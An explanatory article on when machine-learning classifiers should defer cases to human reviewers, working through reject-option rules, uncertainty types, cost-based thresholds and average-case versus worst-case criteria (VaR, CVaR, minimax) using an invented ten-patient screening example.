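# When a model should defer to a human: predictive uncertainty, and the choice between average-case and worst-case decisions

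## What it means for a model to defer, and what "worst case" can mean

A machine-learning model is a program fitted to past examples so that it can make predictions about new ones. Most models return an answer for every input, even when the answer is little better than a guess. A model that can defer decides only the cases where its answer is probably right and passes the rest to a human reviewer, who makes the decision. Deferral suits work with many routine cases and a few hard ones, such as reading screening scans or checking card payments for fraud. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on the idea back to papers by Chow and by Hellman in 1970.

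Designers usually aim for few errors on average. But a rule with a low average error rate can still let through a rare mistake that does great harm. Guarding against that mistake usually means sending more cases to reviewers or accepting more small errors elsewhere. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on what "worst case" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings in the literature.

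### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a clinic screens people for a disease using a model that outputs each patient's probability of having it. The model's decision is to recall the patient for further tests if that probability is at least 50%, and to clear the patient otherwise. The model's confidence is the probability that this decision is right, so a patient with a 10% probability of disease is cleared with 90% confidence.

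A further component, the rejector, compares the model's confidence with a threshold τ. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, write the predictor and rejector as a pair of functions (f, g). The predictor f(x) gives an answer for case x. If the confidence reaches τ, the rejector g(x) equals 1 and the model outputs f(x). Otherwise g(x) equals 0 and the model withholds its answer, which in a deferral system leaves the decision to the reviewer. Chow's rule, from 1970, derives τ from the costs of errors and of review.

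A model abstains when it gives no answer. Deferral is narrower because it also specifies who decides instead. Engineers can build the two differently, and one system can include both. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that choose among listed options. For abstention, the list includes "I don't know", and the model learns in training when to pick it. Deferral happens afterwards, outside the model, where the application that uses it sets a threshold and can change it at any time without retraining.

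The design of a deferral system also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the model either predicts or outputs PASS. Training optimises the result of the whole system, including the decisions the person makes after a PASS. If we judge a system only by the answers the model still gives, it could seem to have improved when it has passed its error-prone cases to a reviewer who does even worse on them.

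Under assistance, by contrast, the person decides every case and the model supplies advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) describes deferral as allocating authority and assistance as allocating information. Its data show that advice can make people less accurate, so keeping a person in charge of every case is not necessarily safer. People who sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time on their own and about 76% of the time when they always saw a model's prediction. On noisy photographs, accuracy rose from about 77% alone to 85% with a short list of likely answers.

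One weakness of deferral is that it leaves the person to resolve the hard cases without help, as *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (2023) points out. People may also judge a case differently once they learn that a model has deferred it. According to *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), earlier studies of deferral did not model this effect.

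### Ten patients

The ten invented patients below come from two clinics, North and South.

| Patient | Clinic | Probability of disease | Model's decision | Confidence | Disease present? | Decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 5% | clear | 95% | no | yes |
| 2 | North | 10% | clear | 90% | no | yes |
| 3 | South | 10% | clear | 90% | no | yes |
| 4 | North | 15% | clear | 85% | no | yes |
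| 5 | North | 20% | clear | 80% | no | yes |
| 6 | South | 20% | clear | 80% | no | yes |
| 7 | South | 20% | clear | 80% | yes | no |
| 8 | South | 40% | clear | 60% | yes | no |
| 9 | North | 70% | recall | 70% | no | no |
| 10 | North | 90% | recall | 90% | yes | yes |

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% probability should turn out positive. Ten patients are far too few to test calibration, but we can use them to illustrate the arithmetic. The probabilities for patients 1 to 7 add up to 1.0, so if the model is calibrated, we would expect about one of them to have the disease, and one does. The probabilities for patients 8 to 10 add up to 2.0, and two of them have the disease.

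Calibration alone does not make a model useful for deferral. If three of ten patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 30% chance of having it is calibrated, but no threshold can separate its easy cases from its hard ones.

The acceptance rate is the share of cases the model decides itself. Most papers call it "coverage", a word that has another meaning for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Selective risk is the error rate, or more generally the average loss, among the cases the model decides itself. If X is a random case, Y its true answer, ℓ the loss and E an average over cases, then

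acceptance rate = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Without deferral, the model decides all ten patients and gets three wrong. With a threshold of 75%, it defers patients 8 and 9 to the reviewer, so the acceptance rate is 80% and the selective risk is one in eight, or 12.5%. With a threshold of 85%, it also defers patients 5, 6 and 7, and the acceptance rate falls to 50% and the selective risk to zero. The zero is partly luck, because the stated probabilities for the five remaining patients imply an average of 0.5 errors among them, a selective risk of 10%. Selective risk also leaves out the reviewer's errors, so it does not change if the reviewer clears patient 8 and the clinic misses a disease.

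Real systems show the same trade-off on a larger scale. On Allahyar and colleagues' test sample, one model answered 81.5% of all questions correctly. Keeping only the answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 leaves 67.9% of the total, and 95.0% of those are correct. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves 56.0%, and 97.4% of those are correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.0 percentage points overall, 1.8 on language tasks and 7.5 on knowledge questions, so the same threshold may not give the same error rate in every subject.

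### Uncertainty that more data can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no source of information would tell them how the coin will land. Uncertainty that comes from chance, as with the coin, is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, as with the word, is called epistemic.

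A single probability does not distinguish a known chance from an unknown one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability α. If α is certainly ½, the probability of heads is ½. If α could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads is the average of those values, which is again ½. Someone who must bet on one toss now can ignore the distinction, and Bayesian statisticians often argue that it is therefore unnecessary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that a decision-maker can often refuse or delay the decision, or look for more information. Deferring to a human is one way for a model to do this.

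Suppose the model gives patient 8 a 40% chance of disease. The clinic may have seen thousands of similar scans, with disease in 40% of those patients. More scans of the same kind would then only confirm the figure. A different test might help, or a reviewer who knows the patient's history, but a reviewer who sees only the same scan may have little to add. Hendrickx and colleagues call deferral in such cases ambiguity rejection. Alternatively, the model may have had no patients of this age in its training data, which would make the 40% an extrapolation. It is then sensible to defer whatever the confidence, and to collect data on such patients. This is novelty rejection, which a confidence threshold can't provide because it requires a check on the input itself. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a rejector of this kind, which withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

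Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the set-up. Two groups of patients may overlap completely on one measurement but separate cleanly once the clinic adds another, in which case the uncertainty that looked like chance was ignorance. More data does not always remove ignorance, either. A model that can draw only straight boundaries will keep making mistakes when the true boundary is curved, however many examples it gets.

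*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a stronger result with a small example. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. The model must predict the label in another region, where it equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1. Data from the training region carry no information about that bit, so the uncertainty stays at one bit however much of it is collected, yet a single observation from the other region removes all of it. In a noisy version, even a small share η of training data from the other region eventually shrinks the uncertainty, but the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. In the screening example, a million more scans from North could leave the model as uncertain about South as before.

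Some researchers think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cause more confusion than they resolve. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the literature uses them for several different quantities, and proposes starting from the decision instead. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action available under one's current beliefs. With squared error as the loss, this gives the variance, and other losses give other measures. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the terms but calls uncertainty "reducible" only with respect to a stated resource. This is useful when designing a deferral system, where the resource might be more scans from the same clinic, scans from another clinic, a further test, or the reviewer's knowledge.

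### Deferral as a way to fail safely

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies to machine learning the approach engineers already used to plan for machines operating outside their normal conditions. It defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and epistemic uncertainty arises when they are not. An outcome counts as a harm only if it is severe enough. Medical diagnosis and prison sentencing fall under this definition, but choosing the top story on a web portal does not. The average is a sound guide for the web portal because it makes billions of low-stakes decisions. In Varshney's view, standard training, which minimises the average loss on past examples, addresses risk but not uncertainty.

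One engineering strategy is "safe fail", as in an electrical fuse or the dead man's switch on a train. Varshney includes here the reject option, in which the model gives no prediction and a human operator examines the case. Models usually defer when their confidence is low, which happens near the boundary between "clear" and "recall". This makes sense where there are many examples and the two groups overlap. But where there are hardly any examples, the boundary's position depends mostly on the assumptions built into the model, so a patient can be far from it, with a confidence of 95%, on almost no evidence. Varshney therefore recommends manual examination for every rare combination of features.

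*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) also points out that a human can take over only when the decision can wait. When decisions must be made in milliseconds, the system needs something like a dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. The comparison with a fuse also makes deferral look somewhat better than it is. After a fuse blows, nothing more has to be decided immediately, but a deferred patient still needs a decision, and the reviewer may get it wrong. Even so, the idea appears in official guidance. Item *MEASURE 2.6* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework calls for a demonstration that a system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

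### What "worst case" can mean

Sometimes "worst case" means the worst outcome of one decision. Patient 1 has a 5% probability of disease. If the clinic clears this patient, the worst possible outcome is a missed disease; if it recalls the patient, the worst is a needless appointment. Under the minimax criterion, the clinic compares only these worst outcomes, so it recalls every patient who could have the disease, however low the probability. Value at risk and conditional value at risk are milder criteria, based on a chosen fraction of bad outcomes. Varshney gives a reason for this kind of caution, which is that a low average error offers little reassurance when a model will see too few patients for its errors to average out.

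"Worst case" can also mean the worst plausible probability distribution, which matters when the model's stated probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the clinics buy a new scanner and cannot rule out that disease among patients 1 to 7 is twice as likely as the model's output implies. If it is, clearing all seven would miss two diseases on average instead of one. A cautious designer calculates each rule's average loss under every plausible distribution and picks the rule whose largest average loss is smallest. The worst case here is still an average. Varshney suggests keeping the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) small, where θ is the unknown condition, R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under it, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model if θ were known. Subtracting R*(θ) prevents a condition under which every model does badly from determining the choice.

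Other writers use "worst case" to mean the worst-served group of people. With a threshold of 75%, the selective risk in the table is 12.5%. But the model decides five cases from North, all correctly, and three from South, one of them wrongly, so the selective risk for South is 33%. Three patients are too few to prove anything, but the same gap across thousands would be serious, and it would still not be visible in the overall figure. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose a ceiling, for example 5/4, on the ratio of a protected group's average loss to everyone else's. A clinic could also meet such a ceiling without helping the patients in South, by letting North's error rate rise.

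## Putting costs on errors and on review

The clinics' model recalls a patient when the probability of disease is at least 50%. That rule makes sense only if a missed disease is no worse than a needless recall, and few doctors would accept that. The confidence thresholds of 75% and 85% were also arbitrary. Once a clinic assigns a cost to each kind of error and to a review, it can calculate the thresholds.

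### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the first such rule for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. A person could inspect any character the machine rejected. The anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints his 1957 and 1970 papers.

In the simplest version, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs t. Let m(x) be the highest probability that the model gives to any answer for case x. If the model answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), so that is also its expected loss. Rejecting costs t for certain. The model should therefore answer when

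1 − m(x) < t, or equivalently m(x) > 1 − t.

With t = 0.2, the model answers only when its most likely answer has a probability above 80%. If the possible answers are "yes" and "no", it answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and rejects in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability does not matter beyond that, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%, so rejection can be worthwhile only if t is below 0.5, a limit that Hendrickx and colleagues also give.

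Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for unequal costs, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The machine works out the expected cost of each possible reading and of rejection, and takes the cheapest. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write this for any table of losses. If ℓ(y, ŷ) is the loss from answering ŷ when the truth is y, the best available answer has an expected loss of

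r*(x) = min over ŷ of Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(y, ŷ), summing over y,

and the model should answer when r*(x) is below the cost of rejection.

### The screening example with unequal costs

Suppose a missed disease costs 100, a needless recall 5 and a review 2, while a correct decision costs nothing. Suppose also that the reviewer never errs, so that a deferral costs 2 and no more. For a patient with probability of disease p, the expected costs are

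clear: 100p

recall: 5(1 − p)

defer: 2

The expected loss is 100p for clearing, 5(1 − p) for recalling, and 2 for deferring. The model should therefore clear when p is below 0.02, recall when p is above 0.60, and defer in between.

Each edge of this band depends on a different error, so the band is not centred on 50%. The lower edge is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed disease, 2/100. The upper edge is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of a needless recall, 1 − 2/5. The model therefore needs 98% confidence to clear a patient but only 60% to recall one, and no single confidence threshold can reproduce that. For example, it sends patient 1 to the reviewer even though it would clear that patient with 95% confidence, but recalls patient 9 without review at 70% confidence.

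The table gives the expected cost of several rules for the ten patients, taking the model's probabilities as correct.

| Rule | Patients reviewed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 50% or more, no review | 0 | 142 |
| Same, but defer below 75% confidence | 2 | 104.5 |
| Same, but defer below 85% confidence | 5 | 50.5 |
| Recall everyone | 0 | 35 |
| Review everyone | 10 | 20 |
| Clear below 2%, recall above 60%, defer the rest | 8 | 18 |

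The 85% threshold happened to produce no errors among the patients the model decided, but its expected cost is almost three times that of the last rule. The last rule costs only slightly less than reviewing everyone, because all ten patients have a fairly high probability of disease. In a programme where most people's probability is well below 2%, the model would clear most of them and the saving would be much larger.

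If no reviewer is available, the clinic should recall a patient when 5(1 − p) is less than 100p, which happens when p is above 5/105, or 4.8%. For applications built on their models, Allahyar and colleagues give the general formula for this threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs. At the threshold, clearing and recalling both cost 4.76 on average, and at any other p the better option costs less. A review that costs more than 4.76 therefore never reduces the average total cost.

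Changing the cost of a missed disease moves only the lower edge. At a cost of 50 the model clears patients below 4%, and at 500 only those below 0.4%. The upper edge stays at 60%, since a recalled patient cannot be a missed case.

A threshold at 2% is demanding because the model must tell a patient at 1% from one at 3%. Chow's derivation assumes the probabilities are exact, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is inappropriate when they are only estimates. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also notes that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident.

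A second model, trained on the first one's past losses, can instead estimate the expected loss directly. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of small photographs to compare this method with the calculation from probabilities. For the weakest classifier tested, the calculation had an average error of 0.28 when a strong model supplied the probabilities, against 1.09 for the best direct estimate. Rescaling the strong model's probabilities raised the calculation's error to 1.71, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the probabilities used.

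Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, instead chose both thresholds from a model's measured rates of true and false alarms. The data were the records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. Tortorella tried seven sets of costs, and in four of them rejection brought no benefit. In the most severe set, a missed case cost 400, a false alarm 200 and a rejection 12.5. The best thresholds were 0.10 and 0.90, and the system rejected 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without. Average utility per case rose from −40.0 to −26.1. The test set was small, at most a fifth of the records. The calculation also includes the cost of a second opinion but no benefit when that opinion is right, so rejection looks less attractive than in the screening example.

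### Where the costs come from

Costs are easiest to state in money. Suppose a bank bears the whole loss from a fraudulent card payment, and a reviewer's time costs €3 per case. If the probability of fraud is p, approving a €400 payment costs €400p on average, so the bank should approve it without review only if p is below 3/400, or 0.75%. For a €20 payment the limit is 15%. A single probability threshold for all payments would waste reviewers' time on small sums or let large frauds through.

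Review also takes time, and the delay may harm some patients more than others. Suppose waiting for the reviewer does harm worth 10 to a patient who has the disease and none to a healthy one. Deferring then costs 2 + 10p. The lower edge rises only from 2% to 2.2%, but the upper edge falls from 60% to 20%, because patients who probably have the disease are better off with an immediate recall. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for both edges when the cost of rejection depends on the true answer.

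In medicine the harms rarely come with prices, but people reveal how they weigh them when they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) takes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At 20% the two possible errors must look equally bad to him on average. A missed cancer is therefore 0.8/0.2, or four, times as bad in his eyes as an unnecessary biopsy. Decision-curve analysis uses this ratio to score a model:

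net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) · pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

where n is the number of patients and pₜ the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the screening model recalls patients 5 to 10, three with the disease and three without, for a net benefit of 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.225. Recalling everyone scores 0.125. Analysts plot the score over a range of thresholds, which is useful because, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (2025) notes, different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds.

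This score weighs the two errors against each other but leaves out the cost of review. A clinic could find that cost by asking its doctors how many scans they would be willing to have reviewed to catch one missed disease. The costs in the screening example imply an answer of 50.

Doctors already reason with a band of this kind. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model published by Pauker and colleagues in 1980, in which a doctor rules a disease out when it is unlikely enough, treats it when it is likely enough and investigates further in between. But the thresholds doctors state can be far from calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when to treat suspected tuberculosis without further tests. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of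 the drugs put the threshold at about 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. A threshold of 2–3% implies that leaving tuberculosis untreated is 32 to 49 times as bad as treating someone who does not have it, while a threshold of 20–50% implies that it is 1 to 4 times as bad.

The physicians are not necessarily wrong. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still well below the professionals' own figure of 52.5%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians count a death they cause as worse than a death they fail to prevent, and that pressure on scarce resources matters too. The threshold also depends on severity, which a single cost per disease would miss. In a South African study of clinicians' responses to hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis of the lungs,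 the threshold was 3.4% for unstable patients in hospital and 79.6% for stable ones.

Groups can try to agree on how harmful each kind of error is. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate students with healthcare experience to list every harm from acting wrongly and from wrongly failing to act, then divide 100 points among them. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the action threshold. For treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, four groups set thresholds between 50% and 53%, but decisions on written cases implied about 36%. For switching patients to second-line HIV drugs, one group chose 24% and another 42% after a second round. A clinic that runs this exercise can expect a range of values rather than one figure.

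### A price, a quota or a ceiling on errors

Franc and colleagues point out that the cost of a rejection is hard to state when it and the cost of an error come in different units, such as minutes of a doctor's time and missed diseases. A designer can instead set a maximum selective risk and defer as few cases as possible while staying within it, or limit the number of reviews and minimise selective risk within that limit. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches, including setting a cost for rejection, lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below some cut-off and rejects those above it.

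A price on review gives the cut-off directly, but with a quota the designer has to estimate it from data, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) explains. Once the model's probabilities are available, the designer can do this without diagnoses, by counting how many cases fall within the band.

A quota therefore acts as an implied price. Suppose the clinics can review three of the ten patients. Every patient's risk p is above 4.8%, so without a review the best decision is to recall them all, and a review saves the expected cost of a needless recall, 5(1 − p). That saving is 4.75 for patient 1, 4.50 for patients 2 and 3, and 4.25 for patient 4, falling to 0.50 for patient 10. The three reviews should go to patients 1, 2 and 3. A clinic with no quota would make the same choice if a review cost between 4.25 and 4.50, so the implied price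 is in that range. If another review costs only 2, the clinics should do more. With eight reviews, the implied price falls to between 1.50 and 3.00. With five, patients 5, 6 and 7 tie for the last place, and the optimal rule is to draw lots among them.

Chow's 1970 paper gives the general relation for equal error costs. Let R be the share of cases rejected and E the share of all cases that the machine gets wrong. The curve of E against R, a forerunner of today's risk-acceptance curves, has the slope

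dE/dR = −t.

The last cases rejected have a confidence of about 1 − t, and a share t of them would have been errors. At t = 0.2, another 100 rejections prevent about 20 errors and give up about 80 correct answers. Chow says the trade is "seldom one for one", and it gets worse as rejections increase, because the remaining cases contain fewer errors.

A limit on selective risk also implies a cost of review, but a less visible one. Suppose the clinics count all errors equally and allow a selective risk of 10%. By the stated probabilities, the model can then decide the cases of patients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, whose chances of error average exactly 10%, although patient 4's is 15%. Now add ten very easy patients, each with a 1% chance of error. The average over all twenty is 9.5%, so the model may decide every case, including that of patient 8, whose chance of error is still 40%. A low selective risk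 can therefore hide bad decisions for individual patients. With fixed costs for errors and review, whether the model decides patient 8's case does not depend on which other patients attend.

A price works better when the clinic can buy more review as needed. If the number of reviewers is fixed, a quota is more realistic, and the clinic can work out the price the quota implies to decide whether to hire another reviewer. A ceiling works when the clinic wants to promise a level of overall quality, but the clinic should also check the riskiest cases that the model still decides.

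### Costs that people dispute or refuse to state

Some people object to putting a cost on a missed disease, and designers can avoid asking them to. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) set one ceiling on the share of positive cases rejected and another on the share of negative cases rejected, then adjust the two thresholds until the system meets both. But any pair of thresholds still implies a set of costs, and *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning* shows how to calculate these equivalent costs. Suppose a committee decides to clear patients whose probability of disease is below 5%, recall those above 90% and review the rest. If every review costs the same, these thresholds make a missed disease as costly as 1/0.05 = 20 reviews and a needless recall as costly as 1/0.10 = 10, so the committee has treated a missed disease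 as only twice as bad as a needless recall. Members who object to setting costs can probably still say whether they intended that ratio.

When people do name costs but disagree, a sensitivity table shows which disagreements affect patients.

| Missed disease | Needless recall | Review | Clear below | Recall above | Deferred, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 2% | 60% | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 4% | 60% | 8 |
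| 500 | 5 | 2 | 0.4% | 60% | 8 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 2% | 33% | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 2% | 80% | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 1% | 80% | 9 |

Raising the cost of a missed disease from 50 to 500 does not change the decision for any of these ten patients, because none of them has a probability of disease between 0.4% and 4%. Doubling the cost of a needless recall, or halving the cost of a review, sends patient 9 to the reviewer. For this group, the doctors should therefore spend their time estimating the cost of a needless recall. In a general screening programme, where many people may fall between 0.4% and 4%, the cost of a missed disease could determine most of the reviewers' workload. Someone who argues for 500 may want more protection against rare disasters than minimizing the average cost can give. A criterion such as conditional value at risk provides that protection more directly than an inflated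 cost.

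## Choosing between average-case and worst-case criteria

If a missed disease has a loss of 100 and a review has a loss of 2, the clinic minimizes its average loss by clearing every patient whose probability of disease is below 2%. A doctor could accept both figures and still feel uneasy about clearing a patient at 1%, since one in a hundred such patients goes home with an undetected disease. The doctor could ask for a higher loss for a missed disease, or the clinic could keep both figures and compare actions by a criterion other than average loss.

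### The criteria applied to one patient

Let ℓ(a, s) be the loss from action a when the truth is s. The clinic can clear the patient, recall them or defer to the reviewer, and the patient either has the disease or does not. A needless recall still has a loss of 5, and the reviewer never makes a mistake.

In this notation, the expected loss that Chow's rule minimises is

expected loss(a) = Σ P(s) · ℓ(a, s), summing over s.

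Minimising expected loss is equivalent to the usual rule of rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarises as choosing the act with the highest expected utility, because a loss is a negative utility. For a patient with a 1% probability of disease, the expected loss is 1 for clearing, 2 for deferring and 4.95 for recalling, so the clinic clears the patient.

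Value at risk (VaR) is a cut-off that losses rarely exceed. If L is the loss from an action, then

95% VaR = the smallest v for which P(L > v) ≤ 5%.

Clearing this patient leads to a loss in only 1% of cases, so the 95% VaR of clearing is 0, compared with 2 for deferring and 5 for recalling. The clinic again clears the patient, and would do so even if the loss from a missed disease were 10,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call it a very serious shortcoming that VaR does not measure how large losses beyond the cut-off might be. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, makes the same point about safety, noting that VaR limits how often failures happen but not how severe they are.

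Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 5%, the worst 5% of outcomes for a cleared patient are the 1% in which the clinic misses a disease and another 4% in which nothing goes wrong. The average loss is (1 × 100 + 4 × 0)/5 = 20. The loss from deferring is 2, so the clinic defers.

The step that fills up the 5% with harmless outcomes is necessary because losses here come in lumps. Averaging only the losses above the VaR would give 100. Averaging all losses at or above it would give 1, because every outcome costs at least 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition splits the lump at the VaR and takes only as much of it as the 5% needs. A formula from their earlier paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gives the same result:

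CVaR = min over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / α }.

For the cleared patient, the formula reaches its minimum at v = 0, where it equals 0 + 1/0.05 = 20. This v is the VaR and the minimum is the CVaR, so one calculation gives both.

CVaR can also be read as an expected loss under distorted probabilities. Simeone writes it as the highest average loss over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as stated. With α = 5% the factor is 20, so the clinic treats a 1% chance of disease as 20% when it considers clearing the patient. Each edge of the deferral band therefore moves 20 times closer to certainty, the lower from 2% to 0.1% and the upper from 60% to 98%. For a single patient, this has the same effect as multiplying the losses from both a missed disease and a needless recall by 20 and minimising the average loss. CVaR makes a difference only when the clinic considers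 many patients together.

The minimax criterion does without probabilities:

choose the a with the smallest value of max over s of ℓ(a, s).

The worst result is 100 for clearing, 5 for recalling and 2 for deferring, so the clinic defers everyone whose diagnosis is not already certain. Minimax regret first subtracts the loss that was unavoidable:

choose the a with the smallest value of max over s of [ℓ(a, s) − min over b of ℓ(b, s)].

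Using regret instead of loss changes nothing in the screening example, because some action has zero loss whether or not the patient has the disease. Now suppose the disease does harm worth 40 even when the clinic finds it at once. With disease present, the loss is 140 for clearing, 40 for recalling and 42 for deferring. Under minimax loss, the clinic now recalls everyone, because the largest loss from recalling is 40, against 42 from deferring. That is odd, since 40 of the 42 would occur whatever the clinic did. The largest regrets are still 100 for clearing, 5 for recalling and 2 for deferring, so the clinic still defers under minimax regret. Varshney's proposal to subtract the loss of the best model under each condition follows the same reasoning.

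The table applies these criteria to the patient at 1% and to the ten patients of the running example.

| Criterion | Clear when p is | Recall when p is | Patient at 1% | Deferred, of ten | Expected cost, ten patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | below 2% | above 60% | clear | 8 | 18 |
| 95% VaR | at most 5% | at least 95% | clear | 9 | 23 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | below 0.1% | above 98% | defer | 10 | 20 |
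| Minimax, minimax regret | 0 | 100% | defer | 10 | 20 |

VaR is less cautious here than the average about missed disease, although people often describe it as a cautious criterion. Patient 1, at exactly 5%, has an expected loss of 5 if cleared. The VaR of clearing that patient is 0, so the clinic clears them, saves a review costing 2, and has the highest expected cost in the table.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

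All the figures so far except those for minimax and minimax regret take p as known. Suppose the clinic can say only that this patient's probability of disease lies between 0.5% and 5%. Distributionally robust optimisation is the formal version of the cautious designer's rule for the new scanner, with 𝒫 as the set of plausible distributions:

choose the a with the smallest value of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(a, s)].

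The largest expected loss is 5 for clearing, when p is 5%, and 4.975 for recalling, when p is 0.5%. Deferring has a loss of 2 whatever p is, so the clinic defers, even if its best guess for p is 1%. More generally, the clinic clears a patient only if the top of the range for p is below 2% and recalls one only if the bottom is above 60%.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) presents the method as a blend of two older ones. It minimises expected loss when the set of distributions contains only one, and it becomes minimax when the set contains every possible distribution.

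A Bayesian would average over the range instead of using its worst value. If every value between 0.5% and 5% seems equally likely, the average is 2.75% and the clinic still defers. If most of the probability is near the bottom of the range and the average is 1%, the Bayesian clears a patient whom the robust decision-maker would not. They therefore disagree about clearing a patient only when the average is below the threshold and the top of the range is above it.

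### The case for the average

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two kinds of argument for maximising expected utility. One rests on representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires that a person can rank any two prospects, that the rankings are transitive, that small enough changes in probability do not reverse a clear preference, and that the preferences satisfy independence. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 5% chance of A to a 5% chance of B when the other 95% is the same in both. Anyone whose preferences meet these requirements chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function.

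CVaR violates the independence axiom. In the screening example, suppose that before the day begins there is a 5% chance that the patient with a 1% chance of disease will attend, and that there is no loss otherwise. Planning to clear the patient leads to a missed disease with probability 0.05%, so its CVaR is 0.0005 × 100/0.05 = 1. Planning to defer leads to a loss of 2 with probability 5%, so its CVaR is 2. By CVaR, the clinic should therefore plan to clear the patient. But once the patient arrives, the CVaR is 20 for clearing and 2 for deferring, so it favours deferral. A clinic that minimises expected loss never has to change its plan in this way.

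These theorems still leave plenty of room for caution, because they do not fix the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Bernoulli's 1738 observation that a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing may be worth 9,000 ducats to a rich man but not to a pauper. Both can be maximising expected utility, because losing 9,000 ducats harms the pauper more. On this view, someone who fears a rare disaster should assign it a loss that reflects how bad it would be, and still minimise expected loss.

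In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi used expected utility to criticize the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice relied on maximin, the counterpart of minimax for gains. Harsanyi argued that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. Minimax leads to such a decision in the screening example if a patient has a one-in-a-million chance of disease. Clearing this patient has an expected loss of 0.0001, which is 20,000 times smaller than the loss from a review. Minimax still requires the review, just as it would for a patient with a 50% chance of disease. This remains true whatever losses the clinic assigns, as long as a missed disease counts for more than a review.

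The other argument is that, over many independent cases, the average loss per case settles near its expected value, so a clinic that minimises expected loss each time will probably have the lowest total loss. This holds only if there are many cases and the errors do not all arrive at once, and both conditions can fail.

### One patient or a whole caseload

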